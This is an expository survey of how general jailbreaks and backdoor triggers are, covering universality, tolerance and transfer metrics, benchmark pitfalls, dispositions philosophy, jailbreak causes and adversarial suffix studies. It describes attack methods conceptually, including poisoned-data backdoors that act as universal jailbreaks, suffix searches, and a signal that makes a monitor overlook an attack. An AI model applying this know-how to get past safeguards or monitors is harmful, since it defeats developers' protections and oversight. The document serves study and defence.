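# Whether jailbreaks and learned triggers work on single inputs or on whole classes of inputs

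## What jailbreaks and triggers are and how their generality is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a huge body of existing writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon, but users keep finding ways round that training. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a method of prompting, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A backdoor is a related weakness, a behaviour that the model learned in training and that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present.

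Jailbreaks and triggers vary widely in how many inputs they work on. A jailbreak may work for only one task or for almost any request a user attaches to it. A trigger may be an exact string of characters or a topic that many different sentences can raise. A developer who learns of a weakness needs to know how general it is to judge how much a fix will achieve and how well tests on a few inputs represent the rest.

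### Refusals and how jailbreaks get past them

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from books, websites and computer code, and picks up dangerous knowledge in the process. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of material they have chosen. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) uses the term "safety alignment" for fine-tuning that aims to prevent harmful outputs. Typically, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or they have raters compare several answers and reward the model for the kind the raters prefer. Both methods adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it is likely to refuse such requests, but most of the dangerous knowledge remains in the model.

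Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model or probe that checks inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited content. (A probe is a small detector that uses the main model's internal activity.) Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system for Claude with one classifier for what the user sends and another for what the model writes. Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes jailbreak the classifiers too, so it sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless.

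Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe jailbreaks formally in *SoK*. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a new prompt. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of the original request. A human or automatic judge compares the response with the original request rather than the transformed prompt, since the transformation may have disguised the attacker's intent.

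Transformations work because safety training leaves unintended gaps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the goal of refusing competes with another goal that training instilled, such as following the user's instructions. In the second, a request arrives in a form that the model understands but safety training did not cover.

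### Backdoors and their triggers

With a backdoor, the bad behaviour comes from training itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. Someone fine-tunes a small model to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. When a user asks the finished model for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the same question begins with the phrase.

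The phrase is the trigger, and it activates a behaviour that Khilar calls the payload. The attack success rate is how often test prompts containing the trigger produce the payload. Clean accuracy is how often the model correctly answers prompts without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. If clean accuracy were low, the model's owner would notice it getting ordinary questions wrong. Ordinary use gives no hint of the phrase, so a tester who knows nothing about it would have to guess it.

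*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional rule inside the model. The condition can be a fixed phrase, a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or a meaning or situation. Triggers based on a meaning or situation are called semantic, while those based on a fixed string or surface pattern are called syntactic. A backdoor can also form without an attacker, when a model learns a conditional behaviour that nobody intended to teach it.

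Jailbreaks and triggers therefore differ in where the behaviour comes from. A jailbreak has to get past a safeguard, whereas a trigger's payload can be any behaviour, including one that no safeguard addresses, such as naming the wrong capital of Peru. The same piece of text can still be both a jailbreak and a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so that a chosen word or phrase later acts as a universal jailbreak and gets the model to comply with whatever request accompanies it.

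### Universality, tolerance and transfer

Calling an attack "general" can mean that the same text works on many requests, that many versions of the text work, or that the text works on many models. Each sense has its own measure, but all three measures start from a score s(a, r, m), where *a* is the attack text, *r* the request and *m* the model. For a jailbreak, the score is 1 if the model does the task when the text accompanies the request, and 0 if it does not. For a trigger, the score is 1 if the hidden behaviour appears, and 0 if it does not.

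**Universality** is the share of a stated set of requests on which the same text works. For *n* requests and one model:

U(a) = [s(a, r₁) + s(a, r₂) + … + s(a, rₙ)] / n

Ben-Tov and colleagues measure the universality of an adversarial suffix, a string that an attacker adds to the end of a request, as the share of requests it works on. A suffix that works on 30 requests out of 100 has a universality of 30%. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares the most universal attacks to master keys and contrasts them with jailbreaks made for a single instance.

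**Tolerance** is how far someone can alter the text before it stops working. Hold the request and the model fixed, write *k* altered versions of the text, and take the average again:

T(a) = [s(a₁, r) + s(a₂, r) + … + s(aₖ, r)] / k

A trigger's measured tolerance depends heavily on which alterations are tested. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses the phrase "format-tolerant key" for a trigger that survives changes of case and spacing but not paraphrase. Versions with altered case or spacing set off the hidden behaviour in 69% of trials, about as often as the original wording (67%), while paraphrases never did. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a trigger that still works after slight rewording but depends strongly on its position in the prompt. Researchers often call tolerant triggers "fuzzy". Tolerance also complicates the idea that a backdoor has one true trigger. Khilar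 thinks it plausible that training a model on one phrase makes close variants effective too, and so prefers to speak of recovering a "trigger-equivalent" token (a token is a word or fragment of a word).

**Transfer** is success on models other than the one on which the attacker found the text. For *h* other models:

X(a) = [s(a, r, m₁) + s(a, r, m₂) + … + s(a, r, mₕ)] / h

This measure counts models, while Xu and colleagues measure how well a batch of attack prompts carries over from a source model to a target model. If 80% of the prompts work on the source and 20% on the target, the cross-model transferability is 20% and the transfer ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. They also calculate how concentrated an attack's success is on a few models, by squaring each model's share of the total success and adding the squares. With four models, this index is 1 if the attack works on only one of them and 0.25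 if it works equally well on all four. The index is also 0.25 if the attack works equally badly on all four, so it means little without the success rates.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish universality from transfer, as does *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), which defines a universal attack as one that works on arbitrary inputs. The distinction matters because an attack can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a string of gibberish that unlocks every request on one model but fails as soon as one character changes would have complete universality and almost no tolerance. A story that gets a model to do one forbidden task, however it is retold, and works on every chatbot on the market would have excellent tolerance and transfer, but its universality on a list of ten requests would be 10%.

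None of the three measures shows how much harm a jailbreak or trigger can do. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity has four axes: universality (also called breadth), how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could come across it. Universality matters particularly for harm when a project has many steps. If an attacker needs answers to ten separate requests, and success on each is independent of the others, a jailbreak with 90% universality gets all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 50% universality, the probability is about 0.1%.

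People who test safeguards call a jailbreak universal if a single method unlocks a wide range of prohibited behaviours, and narrow if it unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing the leading developers' models, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly through the many exchanges that a harmful project requires. Each study sets its own threshold for how wide the range must be. In Anthropic's test of a prototype of its classifiers, a universal jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all ten forbidden queries on a list.

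### What goes into a success score

Each formula depends on a 0 or a 1 that someone had to assign. Three choices can greatly change the result.

The test requests must be ones the model would otherwise refuse. If the model already answers four of the ten requests on a list, a piece of text that has no effect still scores 40%. Relatedly, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that some lists of "harmful" requests contain questions that break no reasonable policy.

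Measured generality also depends on the number of attempts. Chat models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of counting, in which a request counts as unlocked if any one of K attempts works. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With *p* at 1%, that chance is 1% for a single attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. A text with a 1% chance on every request could therefore appear to unlock almost no requests or almost all of them, depending only on the number of attempts, so a universality figure reported without that number is nearly meaningless.

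Chouldechova and colleagues show how the judge's errors also affect the measured success rate. The expected result is the true success rate times the share of real successes that the judge recognises, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a narrow jailbreak works on one request in ten, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes. The expected universality is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, nearly double the true rate. For a jailbreak that works on every request, the expected result with the same judge would be 90%, so the judge's errors make the narrow and universal jailbreaks look more alike than they are.

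### One prompt for each request, or one for all

Developers look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means structured testing that borrows the methods of an attacker. When they learn of one they can make a patch, a change to the model or its filters that is meant to stop it, for example by training a classifier on the new attack. What a patch achieves depends on which of two similar-sounding statements is true of the model:

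- Every request has some prompt that unlocks it.
- Some prompt unlocks every request.

The two statements differ in the order of "every" and "some", which logicians call quantifiers. If a building has a master key, then every lock has a key that opens it, but every lock can have a key even if there is no master key. In the same way, the statement about a single prompt is stronger because it implies the other statement but does not follow from it.

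Two models can have the same number of successful jailbreaks even if the prompts differ in how generally they work. For example, suppose ten prompts are each tried on the same ten requests, and ten of the 100 attempts succeed in each model. In one model, each prompt unlocks a different request. In the other, one prompt unlocks all ten requests and the other nine prompts do nothing.

| | Diagonal: ten narrow prompts | Row: one universal prompt |
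|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts out of 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Requests that at least one prompt unlocks | 100% | 100% |
| Universality of the best prompt | 10% | 100% |
| Requests still open after a patch blocks the best prompt | 90% | 0% |

The top two lines of the table are easy to confuse in the research because both are called "attack success rate". Xu and colleagues define it as a share of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues define it as a share of requests, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates generally count requests despite the name. Neither version distinguishes the two models. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) call the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack unlocks its Union Coverage, and they recommend publishing it next to the success rate of the best single variant. Together, these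 figures distinguish the models. Union Coverage is 100% for both, but the best single variant succeeds on 10% of requests for the diagonal and 100% for the row.

Union Coverage takes the result of the best prompt for each request and averages these results over all requests. The universality of the best prompt is the highest average that any single prompt achieves over the same requests. Union Coverage is therefore always at least as high.

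Measured generality also depends on what counts as the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a single transformation of a request from a jailbreaking *method*, a process that produces transformations. Some methods search for a new prompt for every request. A 100% success rate for such a method shows only that every request has some prompt that unlocks it. If each of ten prompts unlocks only its own request, looking up the right prompt in a list could still be called a single method with 100% universality. That description would be accurate but not very useful, because someone had to find all ten prompts first. Anyone claiming universality needs to state whether the claim concerns a fixed text or a procedure, and how much new work the procedure takes for each new request.

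Blocking one prompt on the diagonal stops one request and leaves nine open, so the developer needs ten patches. Maple and colleagues warn that a defender who concentrates on the best reported variant may miss requests that other variants still unlock. In the row, one patch stops all ten requests. Until that patch is made, though, the row is more dangerous, because an attacker has to find only one prompt to get all ten tasks done.

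The zero in the last line of the table also assumes that the attacker has only one universal prompt. If there were a second, blocking one of them would leave all ten requests open. The requests would also remain open if the universal prompt were tolerant and the patch blocked only its exact wording, because the attacker could change a few words and use it again.

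## How dispositions to fail are classified

A model can have a tendency to fail on a jailbreak that nobody ever finds. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. A glass sitting on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a fragile object has to break under every blow, most blows or just one. The same question arises for a model that misbehaves on only some prompts.

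### Finks, masks and the Achilles' heel

According to the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this analysis false and credits the philosopher C.B. Martin with refuting it.

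The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes Martin's counterexample to the conditional analysis of dispositions, a dead electrical wire attached to a device called an electro-fink. The device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. The wire would therefore conduct if a conductor touched it, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is already live. A fink changes an object's disposition at the moment of the test, while a mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. For example, a glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, but most people would still call it fragile.

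Some philosophers try to save the conditional analysis of dispositions by describing the condition more exactly, for instance as a drop from one metre onto a hard floor with no packing material in the way. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, argue that conditional analyses still fail because of what they call Achilles' heels. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, sets out their example of a concrete block that withstands heavy forces but breaks in a chain reaction if it lands on one corner at just the right angle and with exactly the right force. If fragility were defined by that exact fall, the block would count as fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass that survived one exact drop but broke in every other would still be fragile.

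Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where a C-case is a specific way for the condition to occur. Context determines which proportion is suitable. A concrete block would break in too few cases to be fragile, while a crystal glass would break in enough. The proposal also explains how one object can be more fragile than another, which a single "if" sentence cannot do because it is either true or false.

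The main difficulty is that there are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, so it is unclear how to measure a proportion of them. Suppose a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than one metre. For drops of up to two metres, it breaks over 50% of the range of heights. But impact speed rises with the square root of height, so it breaks over only 29% of the range of speeds, and neither figure is more correct.

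Vetter raises a further problem with an object that has a 99% chance of breaking each time it is dropped. Because it might survive any given drop, it is arguably false that it *would* break in any of them. The proportion of drops in which it would break is then zero, even though the object is plainly fragile. Vetter's solution is to include the outcome of the chance event in each case, so that the object breaks in about 99% of cases. Chat models choose their words with some randomness, so testers need a similar solution, which they can get by averaging over repeated attempts as well as over prompts.

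### Models with an Achilles' heel

Manley and Wasserman's examples are glasses and concrete blocks, so applying their account to language models is an analogy. A C-case would be a complete prompt containing a harmful request, and the model would manifest the disposition by doing the task. Universality is then the proportion of cases in which it does so as the request varies, and tolerance is the proportion as the attack text varies. A narrow jailbreak that works only in its exact wording is an Achilles' heel. If a model refuses every other prompt, it is no more disposed to help with harmful requests than the block is disposed to break. A safety classifier resembles packing material because it can block a harmful answer without changing the model that wrote it.

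The analogy is weakest when someone is looking for the flaw, because a small proportion of failures is much less reassuring about deliberate attack than about ordinary use. A block that breaks in one fall in a million will probably never break by accident. But if one prompt in a million jailbreaks a model, an attacker who tries a million random prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and an attacker who searches intelligently will do better.

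Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the philosophy of abilities, a field close to the study of dispositions, to language models. They argue that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried", and that one lucky success is weak evidence. They treat a jailbreak as a change in background conditions that brings out a capability the model already had. They also let the required reliability vary with the stakes. For a harmful capability such as writing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation.

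A better measure for attacks might be how difficult the weakness is to find. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to define that difficulty for language models. In image recognition, researchers can state exactly how far an attacker may alter a picture. With language models, they usually run a set of existing attacks and rank the models by how well they resist, so the ranking depends on which attacks are in the set.

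### Triggers as strings and triggers as meanings

Researchers mostly classify triggers by what the model reacts to. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) distinguish syntactic triggers, such as a prompt ending in "abc123", from semantic triggers, such as the year being 2028. They consider semantic triggers more important for AI safety because these are closer to how bad behaviour might arise naturally. For example, a model might write insecure code when it detects that it is in real use, or favour job applicants of a particular nationality. They also expect semantic triggers to be easier to trace inside a model, because the model probably has to detect the concept before acting on it. Their tools recovered triggers from simple test models but not in more realistic settings.

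Whether a trigger is semantic or a fixed string mainly predicts whether it survives rewording. Many different sentences can show that the year is 2028, so a semantic trigger should survive, while a fixed string should not. But a fixed string can apply to more prompts, since anyone can add "abc123" to any request, whereas the topic of fruit works as a trigger only in prompts related to fruit.

In a comment on the post, Jan Betley pointed out that some triggers are hard to classify, such as a command to install version 2.12 of PyTorch, a software library. The command is a fixed string, but that version did not yet exist, so a model could also take the command as a sign that the date was in the future. Qin replied that the trigger would count as semantic if the model also reacted to version 2.13 or to new versions of other libraries. Testers can apply this idea to any trigger by writing variants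 that keep the meaning but change the characters, then measuring what proportion of them work. By this measure, a trigger can fall between a fixed string and a semantic trigger, as does the "format-tolerant key" from *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, which still works when its case and spacing change but not when it is paraphrased.

Researchers also distinguish triggers that someone planted from triggers that a model picked up without anyone intending it. Whoever planted a trigger can alter it to measure how much it can change and still work. Testers looking for an unplanned trigger may have no example to alter and know only which behaviour they fear. If Qin and colleagues are right that unplanned triggers tend to be semantic, these should work across more variations than planted ones, and exact-string triggers should come mostly from deliberate attacks. Betley suggested a possible exception,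 though a far-fetched one in Betley's view, in which developers train a weaker, trusted model on the outputs of a stronger model, and the stronger model plants an arbitrary string as a trigger in the weaker one.

### Two causes of jailbreaks

The most influential classification of jailbreaks is by cause. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the same two causes that appear in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy. The first, **competing objectives**, is a conflict between refusing and the model's other goals. A prompt exploits this conflict by making a refusal require the model to disobey a harmless-looking instruction or write an unlikely continuation. The second, **mismatched generalisation**, is a gap between what pre-training covers and what safety training covers.

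Wei and colleagues tested the idea by designing new jailbreaks around each cause. They ran the attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' red-teaming and another 317 that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests and on more than 96% of requests overall. These figures combine the results of all the attacks, so no single prompt necessarily worked on every request. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

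A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the cause. One jailbreak gave the model a list of rules for its answer that made a refusal hard to write. When Wei and colleagues reversed the rules, the model no longer complied with any request in the dataset. The reversed prompt was about as long and as odd as the original, so the jailbreak had probably worked because its rules conflicted with refusing.

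Competing objectives should produce jailbreaks that work on many requests, because an instruction about how to answer can conflict with refusing whatever the request is about. Mismatched generalisation could produce either broad or narrow jailbreaks, depending on what safety training missed. If it missed a form, such as an unusual encoding, an attacker can put any request into that form, but if it missed a topic, the weakness covers only that topic. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes mismatched generalisation narrowly, as a failure to cover specific unsafe queries. It also says that researchers still do not understand well why particular jailbreaks work.

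The causes also differ in how a developer could fix them. Adding examples of an encoding to the safety training may close the gap for every request in that encoding, but there are many other encodings. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will still have competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do. Larger models could make mismatched generalisation worse by learning to understand more forms of request that safety training does not cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques. A model can resist each technique separately and still fail when they are combined, so a developer who patches known techniques one at a time may leave the model vulnerable to combinations of them.

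### Whether safety training goes deep

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière argues from jailbreaks that safety training instils only shallow dispositions. A model that learns to refuse questions about building a bomb will usually also refuse questions about building a missile, but what it learned does not extend to unfamiliar prompts in which being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. Developers therefore have to keep adding patches, each of which covers only prompts that resemble the last attack. Millière also argues that fine-tuning leaves the dangerous abilities in place, citing studies in which a small amount of further training, sometimes on harmless examples, brought the harmful behaviour back.

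Millière contrasts this with how people handle conflicting duties. Someone who comes across a serious accident on the way to meet a friend can weigh their promise to the friend against the need to help, and decide what to do. According to Millière, a language model has no such process and follows whichever disposition the prompt's wording activates most strongly.

Millière argues that some of the attackers' successful stories are plausible, and that models can identify the absurd ones when asked about them directly. This is a reply to the possible objection that the model just fails to notice that the story is absurd. Millière grants that people also fall for confidence tricks even though they can deliberate, but argues that they mostly fail when they are rushed, overloaded or do not notice the conflict, and that training makes them harder to fool.

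Models that write out their reasoning before answering are a harder test for Millière's view, since they appear to deliberate. Millière found that one such model, DeepSeek R1, sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason about written safety rules, and o1 did better than its predecessor on a standard set of jailbreaks, but the most effective ones still succeeded 28% of the time. Millière regards this kind of training as promising. The improvement suggests that depth is a matter of degree. Both models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of how far newer training has progressed.

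*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) reports more recent tests of 12 models. In each test, a model first chose the safe action. The researchers then added a fact that made this action harmful and recorded how often the model stuck with it, a failure they call brittle safety. All 12 models were more brittle on safety questions than on common-sense questions, by an average of 17.4 percentage points. In scenarios about conflicts over resources, every model chose correctly more than 90% of the time at first, but the rate of brittle answers ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%. These results support Millière's claim that good behaviour on familiar questions may not carry over to changed ones. However, the wide range is hard to reconcile with the idea that all current training is equally shallow. The tests also involved no attacker, and a model might stick with its first choice because it doubts the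 new fact.

### Whether jailbreaks show misaligned goals

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Millière. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well has learned a different objective, which leads it to behave differently when conditions change. The author considers only blatant requests, such as for a nerve agent recipe, and argues that the training signal for these was correct because no rater would have rewarded a model for answering. The author adds that the model has read enough to know that answering is wrong, and that companies have strong reasons to fix the problem. Since jailbreaks still work, the author concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause serious harm, and takes this as evidence against "alignment by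 default", the view that capable models will naturally come to share simple human values.

One commenter objected that a language model is not a single agent with a single set of goals. Anthropic similarly compares a pre-trained model to an author who has to imagine the characters in a story, and calls these characters personas. On this view, many jailbreaks make the model switch from simulating the helpful assistant to simulating a different character, while the assistant itself remains aligned. Philosophers would call such a jailbreak a fink, because the prompt creates the disposition it appears to reveal.

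The post's author replied that users need the model as a whole to be safe. Alignment by default would be true only if it were easy both to train a good persona and to make that persona dominant under attack. The commenter agreed that current models do not meet the second condition. They still disagreed about whether the assistant persona itself is well aligned.

Other commenters argued that someone can be tricked into doing harm and still have good values. Some jailbreaks invent circumstances in which helping would be the right thing to do, and a model with no moral sense would have no reason to respond to them. This explains those jailbreaks well, but another commenter pointed out that it does not explain jailbreaks made of gibberish, which give the model no false story to believe.

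These explanations also differ in how many requests a jailbreak should work on. A persona that ignores all rules should comply with almost any request, so a jailbreak that switches personas should be close to universal. A false story has to justify the specific request, so it should work on fewer requests and need rewriting for others. Measuring universality could therefore help show which explanation fits a given jailbreak, although success on many requests would also be consistent with competing objectives.

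### Bad contexts that are not jailbreaks

The same disagreement affects attempts to test models for hidden bad behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in one context but would sabotage its work in a related one, and in some sense has the information needed to report this. Some safety researchers want a method that starts from the good context and finds the bad one. It could, for example, uncover a signal that would make a monitoring model overlook an attack. They want the method to ignore jailbreaks, because any model that can be jailbroken has some context that produces bad output, even if it would never misbehave unprompted.

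Critics doubt that anyone can make this distinction. With enough searching, an attacker can probably find an input that makes a language model write almost anything, so every model would fail a standard that forbids bad output in any context. One suggestion is to worry only if the model keeps choosing harmful steps after the first bad output, without recovering. But a strong jailbreak could also cause a long run of harmful steps.

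Another approach is to estimate how likely the model is to misbehave in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make it do so. This resembles Manley and Wasserman's proposal, with ordinary use determining which cases count. A separate test then measures how much effort deliberate attacks take. A commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar point about cryptography, where every locked system has an input that opens it, the password, and security depends on making that input too hard to find.

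The remaining problem is to define which inputs count as ordinary. A tester could exclude text that a language model rates as very improbable, which would remove most gibberish. But this filter would let through jailbreaks that use a fluent false story, and it might remove a real backdoor trigger, such as the planted string "abc123".

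## Adversarial suffixes found on one request that work on many

Adversarial suffixes, which attackers find by computer search, account for much of the gibberish that a filter for improbable text would remove. Researchers can generate hundreds of them and test each one on hundreds of requests, so there is unusually good evidence about how widely a single suffix works.

### From images to text

The idea began in image recognition. Researchers knew that tiny changes to a photograph's pixels could make a neural network mislabel it, but they had to work out a new change for each photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change that would work on most photographs. If *v* is the change, *x* an image and k(x) the label the network gives it, they wanted a *v* that meets two conditions:

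size of v ≤ ξ

P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition keeps the change too small to notice. The second sets how universal the change must be by requiring it to alter the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of images.

They computed *v* from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others. They let *v* change each pixel value by at most 10, and the highest value in a typical image is about 250. Adding *v* changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the test images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. When they computed *v* for one network and tested it on the others, it still changed 39% to 74% of the labels.

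They propose a geometric explanation. A network divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and the shortest way out of a region points in similar directions for many images. In one test using changes of the same size, a random change altered 10% of labels, a random change built only from 100 of these shared directions altered 38%, and the universal change altered about 85%.

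A network also has many universal changes, which makes repair difficult. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on images altered by a pool of ten such changes, then computed a new one. The new change still altered 76% of labels, compared with 94% before retraining, and repeating the retraining brought no further improvement.

Words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short phrases that cause errors when added to any input. They call these phrases triggers, but unlike backdoor triggers, they were not planted during training. One experiment used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it did follow, adding a single well-chosen word cut accuracy from about 90% to under 1%. Another model that played no part in the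 search did just as badly.

The effective words matched known biases in the training data, so the models had probably learned a shortcut from certain words to certain answers. Such a shortcut works whatever the rest of the input contains, which would explain why the same words worked on many inputs. They were less effective on pairs of sentences that contradict each other, where the best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

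### One suffix for each request or one for all

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the idea to chat models. Their search looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request, since a model that starts this way will often continue. For a suffix *a* and a request *r*, the search uses a loss that is small when agreement is likely:

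L(a, r) = −log P(answer begins by agreeing, given r followed by a)

To attack one request, the search looks for the suffix that minimises L(a, r₁). To attack *n* requests with the same suffix, it minimises the sum:

L(a, r₁) + L(a, r₂) + … + L(a, rₙ)

In principle, separate suffixes can never do worse than a shared one, because every request could simply use the shared suffix:

minₐ [L(a, r₁) + … + L(a, rₙ)] ≥ minₐ L(a, r₁) + … + minₐ L(a, rₙ)

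A single suffix optimised on many requests sometimes succeeds more often than suffixes optimised for one request each. On Llama 2, an open model from Meta, Zou and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests and succeeded on 56% of them. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 requests that the search had not used. On Vicuna, which was easier to attack, all three figures were at least 98%.

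The inequality applies to the best suffixes that exist, which a search may not find. Every search ran for 500 steps, but according to Ben-Tov and colleagues, optimising over *n* requests takes about as much computation as *n* separate searches. The shared suffix may therefore have had up to 25 times as much computation as each separate one. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of success, because a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse. A suffix that has to work on 25 requests may be less likely to exploit a quirk of one request that produces agreement without compliance.

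*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) shows the effect of search budgets more clearly. It describes attacks on Jev, a "typed decision model" from the company TypeSafe. A developer gives Jev a document and a question about it, such as whether a news report is about sport, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer rather than writing text. Jev has no refusal to get past in these tasks, so the attacks are not jailbreaks, but it is still possible to measure whether one suffix works on many documents. An attack succeeded if adding a suffix to the document turned a correct "yes" into a "no". Liu and colleagues banned words related to the question's subject from the suffix so that it could not change the right answer.

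For each of nine datasets, researchers searched for one suffix using ten documents and then tried it on up to 30 others. These shared suffixes flipped the answer for 114 of 264 unseen documents, or 43%. Separate searches, each for a single document, succeeded on 58 of 180, or 32%. A neutral note in place of the suffix flipped no answers.

Each separate search could make 2,000 queries to Jev, so the 20 searches for each dataset could make 40,000 in total. A shared search could try 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, or about 50,000 queries. The two approaches therefore had similar query limits, and they cost $25 and $27. The shared approach used all its queries to look for one suffix, which could then be tried on a new document without further searching.

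The 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap slightly (37–49% and 26–40%), and the shared suffix did better on only four of the nine datasets. But on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, the shared suffix flipped 63% of unseen documents, while separate searches succeeded on 5%. Both groups of documents were random draws from the same pool, so the shared suffix would probably have worked on most of the documents where the separate searches ran out of queries before finding a working suffix. A low success rate for separate searches is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

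### How far a single-request suffix reaches

A suffix optimised for only one request can also be universal. Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single request on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They tried every suffix on 741 harmful requests, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts. An automatic judge graded each answer from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success.

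Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 searches, because the researchers also saved versions partway through. The sample is therefore less varied than it looks, but some suffixes found on a single request still worked on hundreds of requests.

Universality also varied between models. In a smaller experiment with new searches on ten requests, single-request suffixes had an average universality of 11% on Gemma2, 2% on Llama 3.1 and 35% on Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ben-Tov and colleagues then optimised one suffix on all ten requests together, using the same total compute as the ten separate searches, and ran the comparison three times. At least one single-request suffix was more universal than the shared suffix in all three runs on Qwen2.5, two on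 Llama 3.1 and none on Gemma2. An attacker who wants one universal suffix may therefore do as well by running many single-request searches and keeping the best result.

### Why some suffixes are more universal

Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute these differences to what happens just before the model starts its answer. The model receives the request, then the suffix, then a few fixed tokens, called the chat template, that the chat software adds to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

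The model processes the prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers that represents it in context, and a mechanism called attention updates this list with information from earlier tokens. The model generates the first word of its answer from the numbers at the last template token, so whatever contributes most to those numbers strongly influences whether the answer begins with agreement or refusal.

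To measure this influence, the researchers calculate a dominance score. Let **y** be everything that attention adds to the last template token in one layer, and **y**ₛ the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is:

D = (**y**ₛ · **y**) / (**y** · **y**)

The dot stands for a product that is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The scores of all tokens in the prompt add up to 1, so if the suffix has a score of 0.9, it supplies nine-tenths of the update and the rest of the prompt, including the request, supplies one-tenth.

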